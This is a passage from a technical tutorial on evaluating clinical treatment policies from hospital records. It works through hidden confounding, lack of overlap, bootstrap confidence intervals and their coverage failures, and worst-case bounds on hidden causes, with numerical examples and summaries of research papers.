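Given a patient's recorded history, the choice of treatment must be independent of the patient's potential outcomes and future states. If two groups of patients have identical histories and only one group received the drug, both groups would have fared equally well, on average, under any given treatment. Epidemiologists call this sequential ignorability, or sequential exchangeability. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, consider it almost always false when the behaviour policy is unknown, since records omit much of what clinicians notice. In their example of antibiotics on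 admission, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and it also makes the patient more likely to die.

A small example shows how large this error can be. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill and half mildly ill, and the records do not say which. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Survival is 0.5 for severe patients and 0.9 for mild ones whether or not they are treated, so the treatment has no effect. Every policy, including "never treat" and the doctors' own, therefore has a true value of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

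The untreated patients in the records, however, are mostly mild cases. Of every 100 untreated patients, 20 are severe and 80 are mild, so their survival is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. None of the estimators can correct this:

- The direct method predicts 0.82 for everyone, because that is the survival of untreated patients and the records contain no feature that separates them.
- For IPS, the estimated propensity of no treatment is 0.5 for every patient. Each untreated patient has a weight of 2, and the estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 0.82 = 0.82.
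- The doubly robust estimator starts from 0.82, and its residuals average zero.

By the same arithmetic, estimated survival under "always treat" is 0.58, so a treatment with no effect appears to cause 24 extra deaths per 100 patients. A treatment that raised everyone's survival by 0.10 would also look harmful, because survival among treated patients would be 0.68, still well below 0.82. An algorithm searching for the best policy would therefore withhold it.

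More data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The 95% intervals below use the usual approximation and assume that each estimate equals its long-run average of 0.82.

| Patients in the records | Estimate for "never treat" | 95% interval | Contains the true 0.70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.65 to 0.99 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.79 to 0.85 | No |
| 100,000 | 0.82 | 0.817 to 0.823 | No |

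If the records did include severity, IPS would give the right answer. An untreated severe patient would have a propensity of 0.2 and a weight of 5, and an untreated mild patient would have a propensity of 0.8 and a weight of 1.25. Untreated severe patients are 10% of all patients and untreated mild patients are 40%, so the estimate would be 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.9 = 0.70.

The records alone cannot reveal this problem. In a hypothetical second hospital, all patients are alike, doctors choose by tossing a coin, and the treatment itself reduces survival from 0.82 to 0.58. Its records would look the same as the first hospital's: half the patients treated, 58% of them alive, and 82% of the others alive. No statistical test could distinguish the two, yet the value of "never treat" is 0.70 in the first hospital and 0.82 in the second.

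Something similar seems to happen in real intensive-care data. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) used databases from three hospital systems to estimate the effect of mechanical ventilation on the patients who received it. After adjustment for age, sex, severity score and physiological measurements, ventilation still appeared to raise mortality in all three. Plečko and colleagues regard this as a near-certain sign of hidden confounding, because specialists would reject the idea that ventilation harms the patients selected for it. This inference depends on clinical judgement, since statistical analysis alone could not rule out real harm.

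Plečko and colleagues then looked for the missing causes. They propose showing a clinician two patients with similar records, one ventilated and one not, and asking why the decisions differed. They tried a version of this on MIMIC-III, with a language model reading clinical notes in place of the clinician. Of the 20 medical concepts it identified most often, such as fluid around the lungs and pneumonia, they judged 17 to be clinically plausible confounders. Adjusting for these did not significantly change the estimated effect of ventilation. They suggest this is because the notes document such problems for only a minority of patients. Searching the notes may therefore be a poor substitute for measuring the confounders.

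Data from outside the records can sometimes expose confounding. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes comparing average outcomes in observational data with those from a randomised trial. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses data from several hospitals or studies. It assumes that the mechanisms behind treatment and outcome vary independently across sites, so a link between the two mechanisms suggests a hidden cause. These tests can cast doubt on the assumption of no hidden confounding but cannot establish it, because a hidden cause may not show up in the comparison.

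Namkoong and colleagues show that when hidden confounders can influence every decision in a sequence, even a small influence on each can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They argue that in some settings confounding seriously affects only one decision, such as the choice of the first antibiotic in the emergency department, because staff then follow protocols based on recorded measurements. Analysts can compute worst-case bounds for an assumed amount of confounding.

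### Why a Markov state does not settle the matter

Many reinforcement learning studies assume that the patient's state has the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and treatment, the earlier history does not help to predict the next state. An analyst can test this by checking whether earlier measurements improve the predictions. A state that passes the test can still omit confounders, because the test uses only recorded data and clinicians may have chosen treatments based on information that was not recorded.

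Suppose that, in the severity example, each living patient has a 50% chance of being severely ill in every four-hour block, regardless of what happened before. The treatment rates and the chances of surviving the block are the same as above, and the recorded state is only that the patient is alive. Earlier history cannot improve any prediction, so the records satisfy the Markov property. Yet untreated patients survive a block 82% of the time in the records, while only 70% of patients would survive it if nobody were treated. Over five blocks, the estimated survival under "never treat" is 0.82⁵ = 0.37, more than twice the true 0.7⁵ = 0.17.

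Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, prove that, under some technical conditions, the recorded states are Markov exactly when any hidden confounders are "memoryless", meaning they depend on the past only through the current recorded state. Passing a test of the Markov property therefore limits the kind of hidden confounder that may be present but does not rule one out. Temporary distress that a doctor notices at the bedside could be memoryless. A lasting cause such as socioeconomic status usually is not, because earlier records carry further information about it, and the test can detect this. Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise analysts who mainly worry about lasting causes, and whose data fail the test, to improve their measurements instead of using the paper's method.

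Even recorded confounders can be lost when an analyst compresses the history into a simpler state. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) explains that putting sicker patients in the same state as healthier ones brings back confounding by severity, and the algorithm chooses less treatment for all. The choice of state can also be unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. Since no statistical check can confirm that a state is adequate, Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians whether it omits anything they would use to decide.

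### Overlap

Every treatment that the target policy may choose must have some chance of occurring in the records for similar patients:

if π(a | Hₜ) > 0, then b(a | Hₜ) > 0

This condition must hold for every history that patients could reach under the target policy. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways it can fail. A structural failure comes from the way care works. For example, if a hospital never gives a certain drug to patients with kidney failure, its records can't show what the drug would do to them, however many records there are. A random failure occurs when some similar patients could have received the treatment but few or none in the sample did. A larger sample can fix this.

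How patients are selected for a study can also cause a structural failure. Li and colleagues point out that a group consisting only of patients with a heart pump includes no one who was eligible for a pump but did not get one. Records from such a group may help in deciding how to adjust or remove the pump, but they cannot be used to estimate the value of a policy of withholding it.

Analysts can check overlap more directly than the other conditions, by plotting the estimated propensities in each treatment group and looking for values close to 0 or 1. They should do this for clinically important subgroups as well as overall because, as Zhao notes, millions of records may still contain almost nothing about a rare treatment in a rare condition. They should also treat the propensity model with some caution, since it can assign a small positive probability to a treatment that no similar patient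 ever received.

Learned policies are especially likely to recommend treatments for which the records contain little data. Gottesman and colleagues found that their algorithms tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithms rated minimal treatment, for which there was almost no data, above treatments with known bad results.

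Recording more of what clinicians know removes confounding, as the previous condition requires, but it also reduces overlap by making their choices more predictable. Suppose the doctors in the earlier example had treated all the severe patients, and the records included severity. There would be no hidden cause, but also no untreated severe patients. The survival rate of severe patients without treatment could be anything from 0 to 1, so we could say only that the value of "never treat" lies between 0.45 and 0.95.

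### What the remedies for poor overlap change

All of the common remedies avoid the patients or treatments about which the records contain little information, so they estimate a different quantity from the original one. In a hypothetical hospital, 30% of patients are frail, and doctors give a drug to 2% of the frail patients and 40% of the others. The drug lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points in the frail patients and raises it by 10 points in the others. We assume that the records include frailty and that there is no hidden confounding.

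| Remedy | What the estimate compares | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The drug for everyone against the drug for no one | +1 point |
| Trimming at 5% and 95% | The same, among patients who are not frail | +10 points |
| Overlap weights | The same, counting patients more when doctors are divided | +9 points |
| Only common treatments | The drug for all who are not frail and for no frail patient, against current practice | +4.3 points |
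| Abstaining | The drug for all who are not frail and the doctors' own choice for the frail, against current practice | +4.2 points |

Trimming drops patients whose propensities fall outside a chosen range. In the example it removes the frail, whom the drug harms, so "+10 points" would be a badly misleading estimate of the effect on the whole hospital. Overlap weights avoid a sharp cut-off by weighting each patient by e(1 − e), where e is the probability of receiving the drug, so the frail count for very little. Liu and colleagues note that a good trimming threshold is often hard to choose, and that methods designed to make the bias from trimming vanish in large samples work only for random failures of overlap.

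Trimming is harder when decisions come in sequence, because a patient with good overlap on admission may lose it on the second day. Dropping that patient afterwards would define the study group by events that treatment influenced. McClean, Levis and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions*, propose a rule that a hospital could follow. At each step, patients whose clinician would give the target treatment anyway receive it, and the others switch to it with a probability that can fall to zero where overlap is missing. The value of this rule remains identifiable when overlap fails, but it is the value of moving more patients to the treatment, not of giving it to everyone. Identifying it also requires a stronger no-confounding condition, which covers shared causes of present and later treatment choices as well as shared causes of treatment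 and outcomes.

An analyst can instead restrict the policy to treatments that clinicians commonly give. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which similar patients with low blood pressure received different treatments. They reduced 102,844 time points to 19 "decision regions", let the policy choose only in those regions, and kept usual practice elsewhere. The effective sample sizes of their three learned policies ranged from 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The estimates concern small changes to existing care, and a good treatment that clinicians rarely use would never be an option.

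A policy close to clinicians' usual practice can still match few patients' treatment over a long stay. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, and only 167 of 3,855 patients received treatment that matched it throughout. Their stays averaged 6 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, so the estimate mostly described short stays.

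Better overlap also doesn't remove the problem of unrecorded causes, and may draw attention to the places where they matter most. When two patients have similar records but receive different treatments, the reason may be something their doctors saw but didn't record. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of Zhang and colleagues' three learned policies recommended no treatment, although the doctors were divided. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have had a poor outlook whatever the doctors did. The policies could also have made this recommendation because the treated patients were sicker in ways the records didn't show.

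*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a policy abstain as well as choose "treat" or "do not treat". Abstaining passes the decision to an expert or an established policy. If that expert is the treating clinician, the estimate uses those patients' recorded outcomes without reweighting, because they already result from the clinicians' own choices. The resulting value is for the policy and clinicians together, and it assumes that clinicians will treat the patients left to them as they did in the records.

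### The same practice and population at deployment

The patients who will receive the policy must resemble those in the records and respond to treatment in the same way. The distribution of x, the distribution of r given x and a, and the way the state changes from step to step must all be the same in both settings. In the severity example, a hospital with 80% severe patients would have a survival rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, so even a perfect estimate of the first hospital's value, 0.70, would be too high for the second. If the records include severity, the analyst can reweight them to the new mix of patients. Reweighting does not correct for different nursing, a newer drug or another way of measuring the same feature.

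Analysts often test a policy on a random subset of the records, which hides differences between hospitals and periods because the subset comes from the same wards and years. Zhao recommends splitting the data by hospital and calendar period instead. This can show whether an estimate would have held up in the past or elsewhere, but not whether it will hold after the policy changes care. A policy that departs far from current practice may lead patients into conditions that were rare in the records, so patients who resemble those in the records on admission may no longer resemble them by the third day.

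## What the bootstrap measures, and when its intervals fail

Even when the records meet every condition above, the estimated value of a policy depends on which patients happened to come to the hospital. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, draws new samples from the patients on record to approximate how much this estimate would vary from one group of patients to another.

### Drawing patients with replacement

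For a cohort of n patients, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw n patients at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep each patient's whole record together.
2. Refit the propensity model and the outcome model on this resample.
3. Recompute the estimated policy value.
4. Repeat these steps many times, say 2,000, and sort the results.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles (here the 50th estimate from each end) as a 95% interval. For a 95% lower bound, take the 5th percentile (the 100th smallest estimate).

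A procedure for 95% intervals should produce an interval that contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The actual proportion is called coverage, and it describes the procedure, not any single interval. Researchers can measure coverage only where they know the true value, as in a simulation.

The five warfarin patients have 5⁵, or 3,125, equally likely resamples, few enough to list. About a third (0.8⁵ = 33%) leave out patient 5, who carries 71% of the weight. With the weights held fixed, SNIPS is at least 0.71 in every resample that includes patient 5, but can be anything from 0 to 1 in the others. The 95% interval for SNIPS runs from 0.24 to 1, so we learn very little from the estimate of 0.93. The interval for IPS runs from 0.25 to 13. Large cohorts have the same weakness if one patient carries most of the weight, because any given patient is missing from about 37% of the resamples.

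Some analysts use a "pivot" interval, which subtracts each percentile from twice the original estimate. For the five patients it runs from 0.86 to 1.62, and most of those values are impossible. The two kinds of interval agree in large samples when the estimates are spread symmetrically.

The bootstrap must resample whole patients because the steps of a hospital stay depend on one another. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hao and colleagues showed this in 2021 with experiments on FQE, where resampling single steps ignored the dependence and could misstate the error. If patients in the same hospital tend to fare alike, the analyst should likewise resample whole hospitals, which works only with more than a handful of them.

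Analysts are most tempted to skip step 2, because refitting 2,000 models is slow. Suppose an outcome model predicts a success rate of 0.8 for every patient under the policy. If the analyst resamples patients but doesn't refit the model, every resample gives 0.8 and the interval has no width, even if the model was fitted to only 20 patients.

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, measured how often intervals cover the true value when the outcome model is not refitted. The benchmark uses simulated logged decisions and concerns rules that give a limited treatment to the people with the highest scores. Across 2,160 intervals per estimator, the 95% intervals covered the true value 89% of the time for the direct method, 95% for the doubly robust estimator, 96% for IPS and 98% for SNIPS. The doubly robust estimator probably kept its coverage because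 its weighted residuals bring the scatter of real outcomes into each patient's contribution, whereas the direct method averages only predictions. Refitting therefore matters most for direct methods such as FQE.

### Errors that every resample shares

The bootstrap measures sampling error, so an error that is the same in every resample does not widen the interval. Hidden confounding is the most serious error of this kind. Bootstrapping the records in the hidden-severity example would still give an interval around 0.82, although the true value is 0.70.

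A lack of overlap can make a bootstrap interval narrower. If no frail patient in the records received a drug, no resample contains one who did. The model fitted to each resample then predicts frail patients' outcomes on the drug from those of less frail patients, in much the same way each time. The interval may therefore look precise even though the records contain no data on how frail patients respond to the drug.

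The reward is also the same in every resample. If it scores a change in organ function after 48 hours, the interval describes that score, which a policy could improve without saving lives. Other choices, such as the length of a time step or the grouping of patients into states, add uncertainty that the interval omits unless the analyst repeats them in each resample. Averaging an ensemble of propensity models solves none of these problems, because it makes the weights more stable without varying the patients.

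An outcome model of the wrong form is another error that all the resamples share, so as the records grow, the estimates cluster more tightly around a wrong value. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, show that when an estimate comes from simulating patients with a fitted model, its bias is at most 2L × r_max × √(2D). Here L is the number of steps, r_max is the largest possible reward at any step, and D measures how far the model's simulated courses of treatment diverge from real ones under the target policy. For 18 steps, a largest reward of 1 and a small divergence of 0.01, the limit is 5.1. If the only reward is survival, the true value cannot exceed 1, so the limit is no use as a safety margin. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that it is too loose to subtract from a lower bound, and use it instead to identify settings in which a model's estimates are misleading.

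### Rare patients with heavy weights

The bootstrap interval is wide when the sample includes heavily weighted patients, such as patient 5. A sample that happens to include none of them is more dangerous because its interval can be too narrow.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 10% of them frail, and the target policy gives everyone a drug. Doctors gave frail patients the drug 1% of the time, so a treated frail patient has a weight of 100. They gave it to the others half the time, so a treated patient in that group has a weight of 2. The drug succeeds in 20% of frail patients and 80% of the others, so the true policy value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. On average, the records contain one treated frail patient.

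| Treated frail patients in the records | Share of cohorts | Typical SNIPS estimate | Does a typical 95% interval contain 0.74? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.80 | No |
| One, with a success | 7% | 0.82 | No |
| One, with a failure | 29% | 0.72 | Yes |
| Two or more | 26% | Varies | Usually |

In the top row, the interval typically runs from 0.76 to 0.84. Every resample lacks the patients who would have lowered the estimate, so the interval is too high and too narrow. Across all cohorts, the interval contains the true value only about 60% of the time.

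When these cohorts contain no treated frail patient, the effective sample size is still about 450, which does not indicate a problem. The average weight is more informative. It should be close to 1 but is about 0.9, because the frail patients' share, about a tenth, is missing.

Li found a milder version of the problem in the benchmark, where a floor on the propensities kept every weight at 50 or below. Coverage for IPS fell from 96% overall to 89% when the simulated past decisions took no account of the target policy and overlapped little with it. Low effective sample sizes identified the risky situations fairly well when Li computed them from the true propensities, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The score fell to 0.54 with propensities from a logistic regression. With one constant propensity for everybody it was 0.05, which means the check ranked the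 situations almost in reverse. A constant propensity hides the differences between weights, so the effective sample size reflects only how many people matched the policy.

### What the theory guarantees

Some methods guarantee a lower bound for any number of patients. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest possible weight. If the weights can reach 20 and the reward lies between 0 and 1, a 95% lower bound that is 0.05 below the IPS estimate needs about 240,000 patients. For the 18-step example with 80% agreement, where the weight reaches 56, the same bound needs 1.8 million patients.

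Hanna and colleagues report that Thomas and colleagues developed a tighter inequality for such weights in 2015, and found that bootstrapping needed about a tenth as much data. Unlike the inequality, however, bootstrap bounds only approximate the chosen error rate and don't guarantee staying below it, so Hanna and colleagues call them "semi-safe".

Hanna and colleagues proposed two bootstrap methods. The first refits a model of how patients change from step to step on each resample, then simulates the target policy in it. The second bootstraps the weighted doubly robust estimator, but to save time they fitted its outcome model once and reused it for every resample. Li's results suggest that this shortcut does less harm with a doubly robust estimator than with a direct one. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, both methods needed much less data than importance sampling. They recommend the doubly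 robust method where the model may be badly biased.

*Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) shows that bootstrapping a direct method is valid when rewards are bounded and every combination of state and treatment the target policy can reach has at least some fixed probability of appearing in the records. Coverage then approaches the intended level as the number of records, n, grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Even under these conditions, intervals from small samples are generally too narrow. With a single record, every resample is identical and the interval is a point.

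The overlap condition matters because the bootstrap works only if a small change in the data produces a small change in the estimate. If no patient in some state has received a treatment, the method uses a default prediction. Adding one patient in that state who did receive it replaces the default with that patient's outcome, and the estimate can jump. Kostrikov and Nachum prove that bounded weights are not enough to prevent such jumps. They also note that the overlap condition almost never holds for continuous states or treatments, which would include blood pressure and drug doses.

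They propose two remedies. One smooths the jump by blending the observed outcomes with a default. Suppose a treatment makes up 1% of the records and succeeds 60% of the time, the default is 50%, and the blend gives the default the weight of another 1% of the records. The blended success rate is 55%. The bootstrap then works without any overlap condition, but its interval is for the policy value computed with 55% rather than 60%, and adding patients does not remove the difference. The other remedy adds two copies of every record, one with a higher reward and one with a lower reward, to make up for the variation that small samples lack. It tends to make intervals too wide, and the analyst must choose how much noise to add.

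Kostrikov and Nachum treated the recorded steps as independent draws, but steps from the same patient are not independent. Hao and colleagues resampled whole courses of treatment and applied FQE to each resample. According to Wang and colleagues, Hao's group proved that the resulting intervals reach the right coverage in large samples if the value function is linear in known features and the same rules govern every step.

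### Resampling from a fitted model

Two papers from 2026 replace resampling with simulation. The analyst calculates the proportion of times each state and treatment led to each next state, uses these proportions to simulate cohorts under the behaviour policy with the same number of patients and steps as the original, and runs the estimator on each one. A simulated patient can combine parts of different records, for example by going from state A to state B as one patient did, then from B to C as another did. This assumes that the state has the Markov property, which resampling whole patients does not require.

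Wang and colleagues compared this method with resampling whole courses. In a small problem with two states and ten steps, the simulated intervals were narrower and about as reliable. With 100 courses, the 95% intervals had 93% coverage and an average width of 1.36, compared with 92% and 1.53 for resampling. Results were worse in a second test, where the behaviour policy differed sharply from the target policy. In that test, an agent walks beside a cliff and loses 1 point per move and 50 for a fall.

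| Recorded courses | Resampling whole courses: coverage | Average width | Simulating from a fitted model: coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 944 | 72% | 687 |
| 100 | 99% | 67 | 86% | 96 |
| 200 | 94% | 5.6 | 88% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 93% | 3.5 | 95% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.5 | 94% | 2.5 |

An interval 944 points wide contains the truth but cannot guide a decision, so good coverage alone is not worth much. Wang and colleagues describe the simulated intervals as much shorter than the resampled ones, but with 100 courses the simulated intervals were wider on average and covered the truth less often. Each coverage figure comes from 100 repetitions, so its standard error is about two percentage points when true coverage is 95%. The shortfalls at 50 and 100 courses are therefore real, but the differences from 500 courses upwards may be due to chance.

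*Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains* (Su, Banerjee and Klabjan, 2026) reports better results on RiverSwim, a test problem with six states and two actions in which the behaviour policy seldom reaches the states furthest upstream. Over 1,000 repetitions, the 95% percentile intervals for fixed target policies covered the true value about 92% to 97% of the time when there were at least 500 recorded steps. Resampling whole courses did worse. Each course was 50 steps long, so 500 steps gave only ten courses to resample. Coverage was weakest for the rarely visited states.

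Their proof realistically allows clinicians' choices to depend on a patient's earlier history, although they tested only a behaviour policy that doesn't depend on that history. The proof also requires every combination of state and treatment to keep appearing as the records grow. RiverSwim has 12 such combinations, while the sepsis model of Gottesman and colleagues, with 100 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, has 2,500, many of which rarely occur in practice.

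### Choosing the best policy on the same patients

So far we have assumed that the analyst fixed the policy in advance. Often the analyst instead chooses the policy by searching the same records used to evaluate it, which makes its estimated value too high on average.

Suppose ten drugs all succeed in 60% of patients, and the records contain 100 randomly assigned patients for each. On average, the drug with the best record will show a success rate of about 67.5%. If the analyst bootstraps the whole comparison, picking the best drug again in each resample, the winners average about 70.7%, because selecting the highest rate again adds more upward bias.

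Su and colleagues prove that their intervals remain valid for the value of the best policy only if, in each state, one treatment is better than all others by some margin. When two treatments tie, a tiny change in the data can change which one appears better. The maximum of two estimates is not smooth at a tie, so the usual theory fails. Ties and near-ties are common in medicine, because clinicians often disagree when the options are about equally good.

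One remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws fewer patients (m) than the cohort contains (n) and rescales the spread of the resulting estimates to the full sample size. Suppose two equally good drugs each have 10,000 patients. Their observed success rates will differ by chance, typically by less than one percentage point. Ordinary resamples vary by about as much as this gap, so the gap distorts the result. Resamples of 100 patients per drug vary ten times as much, so the gap hardly matters and the resamples behave as they should for equally good drugs.

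Chakraborty, Laber and Zhao (2013) developed the method for treatment policies with several stages. They chose m, the resample size, from the data, using smaller resamples when more patients appear to be near a tie. If m is too small and there is no tie, the intervals are wider than necessary. Nie and colleagues use smaller resamples because the ordinary bootstrap can misjudge an estimator's error when a few extreme values dominate. Smaller resamples still cannot include kinds of patients missing from the records.

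The optimism also affects policies that a flexible algorithm learns. In eight of Li's simulated settings with known effects, the doubly robust estimator overstated the value of a policy learned on the same data by 6% to 39%. Fitting the outcome model on separate people, a common safeguard, increased the bias by 16% to 36%. The policy had favoured people whose recorded outcomes were good partly by luck. An outcome model fitted to other people predicts ordinary outcomes for this group, so the group's residuals are positive and the correction adds the luck back into the estimate. Fitting the outcome model separately therefore protects the estimate for a fixed policy, but not for one chosen using the same outcomes.

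Learning the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another, then rotating the parts, did reduce the bias, by 58% to 92%. The result estimates the value of the learning procedure, not of the one policy that the full data would produce. Seven of the eight settings use the features of the same 672 people, so the evidence is narrower than eight separate datasets would provide. Li found no upward bias in three datasets from randomised experiments with yes-or-no outcomes.

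When the same patients are used to search for a policy and to estimate its value, the estimate tends to be inflated. A bootstrap that holds the learned policy fixed does not correct this, so the lower end of its interval is inflated too. Both the estimate and the interval should come from patients who were not used in the search.

### Requiring a lower bound above current care

A cautious hospital might deploy a policy only if the lower bound on its value exceeds the value of current care. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues proposed a method that improves an existing policy in steps and applies a safety test to each step. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, combine such a test with policies that may differ greatly from the behaviour policy. In each round, their method requests new records, splits them into training and test parts, and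 updates the policy on all the training data so far. It then bootstraps a lower bound on the policy's value using only the new test data. Training stops when this bound exceeds the estimated value of the behaviour policy. The analyst chooses δ, the accepted risk of deploying a policy worse than current care.

Fresh test data in each round prevents the policy from adapting to the test, but the chance of a mistaken pass still grows with the number of rounds. Suppose the learned policy is never better than current care and each test has a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping the overall risk at 5% would require a risk of about 0.5% per round, and the more conservative lower bounds this requires would make each test much harder to pass.

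The value of current care is also an estimate, so comparing the policy's lower bound with a single figure ignores part of the uncertainty. An analyst can instead bootstrap the difference between the two values, computing both in each resample. This also accounts for both estimates coming from the same patients.

The rule can approve a harmful policy if the interval is wrong. Suppose that, in the hidden-severity example, treatment raises everyone's survival by 0.10. Current care then has a value of 0.75. The estimate for "never treat" is 0.82, and with 1,000 patients its interval starts at 0.79, so the rule approves the policy. Its true value is 0.70, so deploying it would cause five more deaths per 100 patients than current care. The rule also favours methods that understate their uncertainty. When almost no patients matched a policy, a direct method can extrapolate and give a narrow interval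 that leads the rule to approve it, while importance sampling would lead the rule to reject it.

### Adding simulated patients to real ones

When few patients match a policy, an analyst may want to simulate more with a model trained on the records. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, show that treating simulated patients as real is a mistake. They studied potassium replacement in MIMIC-IV, a later release of the intensive-care database, using patients on lower doses to evaluate the dosing of those on higher doses. Importance sampling on the real patients gave a bootstrap interval 1.09 wide. Adding simulated patients narrowed the interval to 0.007, and it no longer contained the reference value of 0.746. The extra patients nearly eliminated the sampling error but did not remove the model's bias.

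Mandyam and colleagues propose two methods that use real patients to correct the simulation. DR-PPI estimates the average value of a policy. It fits a simulator on half of the patients, and adds a correction from the other half:

V = (average simulated reward under the policy) + (average over the real patients of wᵢrᵢ − mᵢ)

Here wᵢrᵢ is patient i's weighted reward and mᵢ is the average reward of simulated patients who start in the same condition and follow the target policy. The halves then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of the two results. The interval comes from a normal approximation, not the bootstrap. Its coverage is correct in large samples even if the simulator is wrong, as long as the weighting is sound.

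Simulating more patients makes the first average more precise but not the correction, whose precision depends on the number of real patients and their weights. The weight also multiplies the whole reward, whereas the doubly robust estimator weights only the residual. For patient 5 in the warfarin example, the correction is 20 × 1 − 0.9 = 19.1, compared with 2 in the doubly robust estimate. If the simulated patients start in the same conditions as the five real ones and their rewards match the outcome model's predictions, DR-PPI returns 0.70 + 4.55 = 5.25, the same impossible figure as IPS.

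On MIMIC-IV, the DR-PPI interval was 1.19 wide, no narrower than the importance sampling interval. In a sepsis simulator, where Mandyam and colleagues judged the fitted model to be good, it was 1.19 wide, compared with 1.48 for bootstrapped importance sampling. They recommend computing both intervals and using the narrower one, but choosing the narrower of two 95% intervals on the same data can lower the coverage below 95%.

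CP-Gen, the other method, estimates the value for patients who start in one particular condition. It simulates such patients, then adds a band based on how far simulated rewards have differed from real ones, with weights to account for the change of policy. Since few real patients share exactly the same starting condition, it pools similar patients, and the guaranteed coverage falls as the pooling becomes coarser. On MIMIC-IV, its interval was 0.13 wide, compared with 1.00 for an earlier method of the same type.

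Across four test problems, including inventory management and a simulated robot, the 95% intervals covered the reference value 96% to 98% of the time for DR-PPI and 92% to 98% for CP-Gen. Each figure comes from only 25 or 50 repetitions, so all are compatible with 95%. Coverage fell when Mandyam and colleagues deliberately gave the methods wrong propensities. In the inventory problem, each of 11 actions had a true probability of 0.091. With an error of 0.01 in ten of these probabilities, coverage was 90% for DR-PPI and 84% for CP-Gen. With an error of 0.02, coverage was 82% for DR-PPI and still 84% for CP-Gen.

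## Adversarial methods: planning for the worst case

Unlike the bootstrap, which resamples the patients and keeps every assumption fixed, adversarial methods vary an assumption and leave the patient data unchanged. The analyst decides how wrong the assumption could be, and an algorithm searches within that limit for the version that damages the estimate most. Researchers call this search the adversary because it maximises the error that the rest of the method tries to minimise. If a policy still looks better than current care in the worst case, that conclusion does not depend on the assumption being exactly right.

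Opponents control different things, and a method that guards against one problem usually does nothing about the others.

| The opponent picks | The method guards against | It still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden cause of limited strength | Unmeasured confounding in the records | Overlap, and a correct limit on the hidden cause |
| A function of the recorded features on which the compared groups differ | Imbalance that remains after weighting | No unmeasured confounding |
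| A function of states and treatments that exposes wrong weights | Errors in the weights for long sequences | No unmeasured confounding, and a Markov state |
| A patient population unlike the recorded one | Changes between the records and deployment | No unmeasured confounding in the records |

An opponent can also pick the worst propensity model among those that are plausible given the records.

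### Limiting the strength of a hidden cause

No estimator can correct for a cause that the records omit, but an analyst can ask how strong the cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, limit how far it may shift the odds of treatment. Let e be a patient's propensity given the recorded features, and e* the true propensity, which also depends on the hidden cause. For some number Γ (gamma) of at least 1, they assume

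1/Γ ≤ [e*/(1 − e*)] / [e/(1 − e)] ≤ Γ

A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. With a Γ of 2, a patient whose propensity is 50% when estimated from the records could have a true propensity anywhere from 33% to 67%.

The limit on the odds also limits the weight 1/e*, which must lie between 1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/e − 1). In the warfarin example, with Γ = 2, patient 1's weight of 1.25 could be anywhere from 1.13 to 1.5, and patient 5's weight of 20 could be anywhere from 10.5 to 39. Hidden confounding therefore distorts the estimate most where overlap is already poor.

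The opponent chooses weights within these limits to make the self-normalised estimate as low as possible. The computer can find these weights quickly by sorting the patients by reward, giving the highest allowed weights to everyone below a cut-off and the lowest to everyone above it, and trying different cut-offs until the estimate stops falling.

In the hidden-severity example, every patient has a recorded propensity of 0.5, so a Γ of 4 allows weights from 1.25 to 5. Of the untreated patients, 82% survived. The worst case for "never treat" gives these survivors a weight of 1.25 and the patients who died a weight of 5:

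(0.82 × 1.25) / (0.82 × 1.25 + 0.18 × 5) = 0.53

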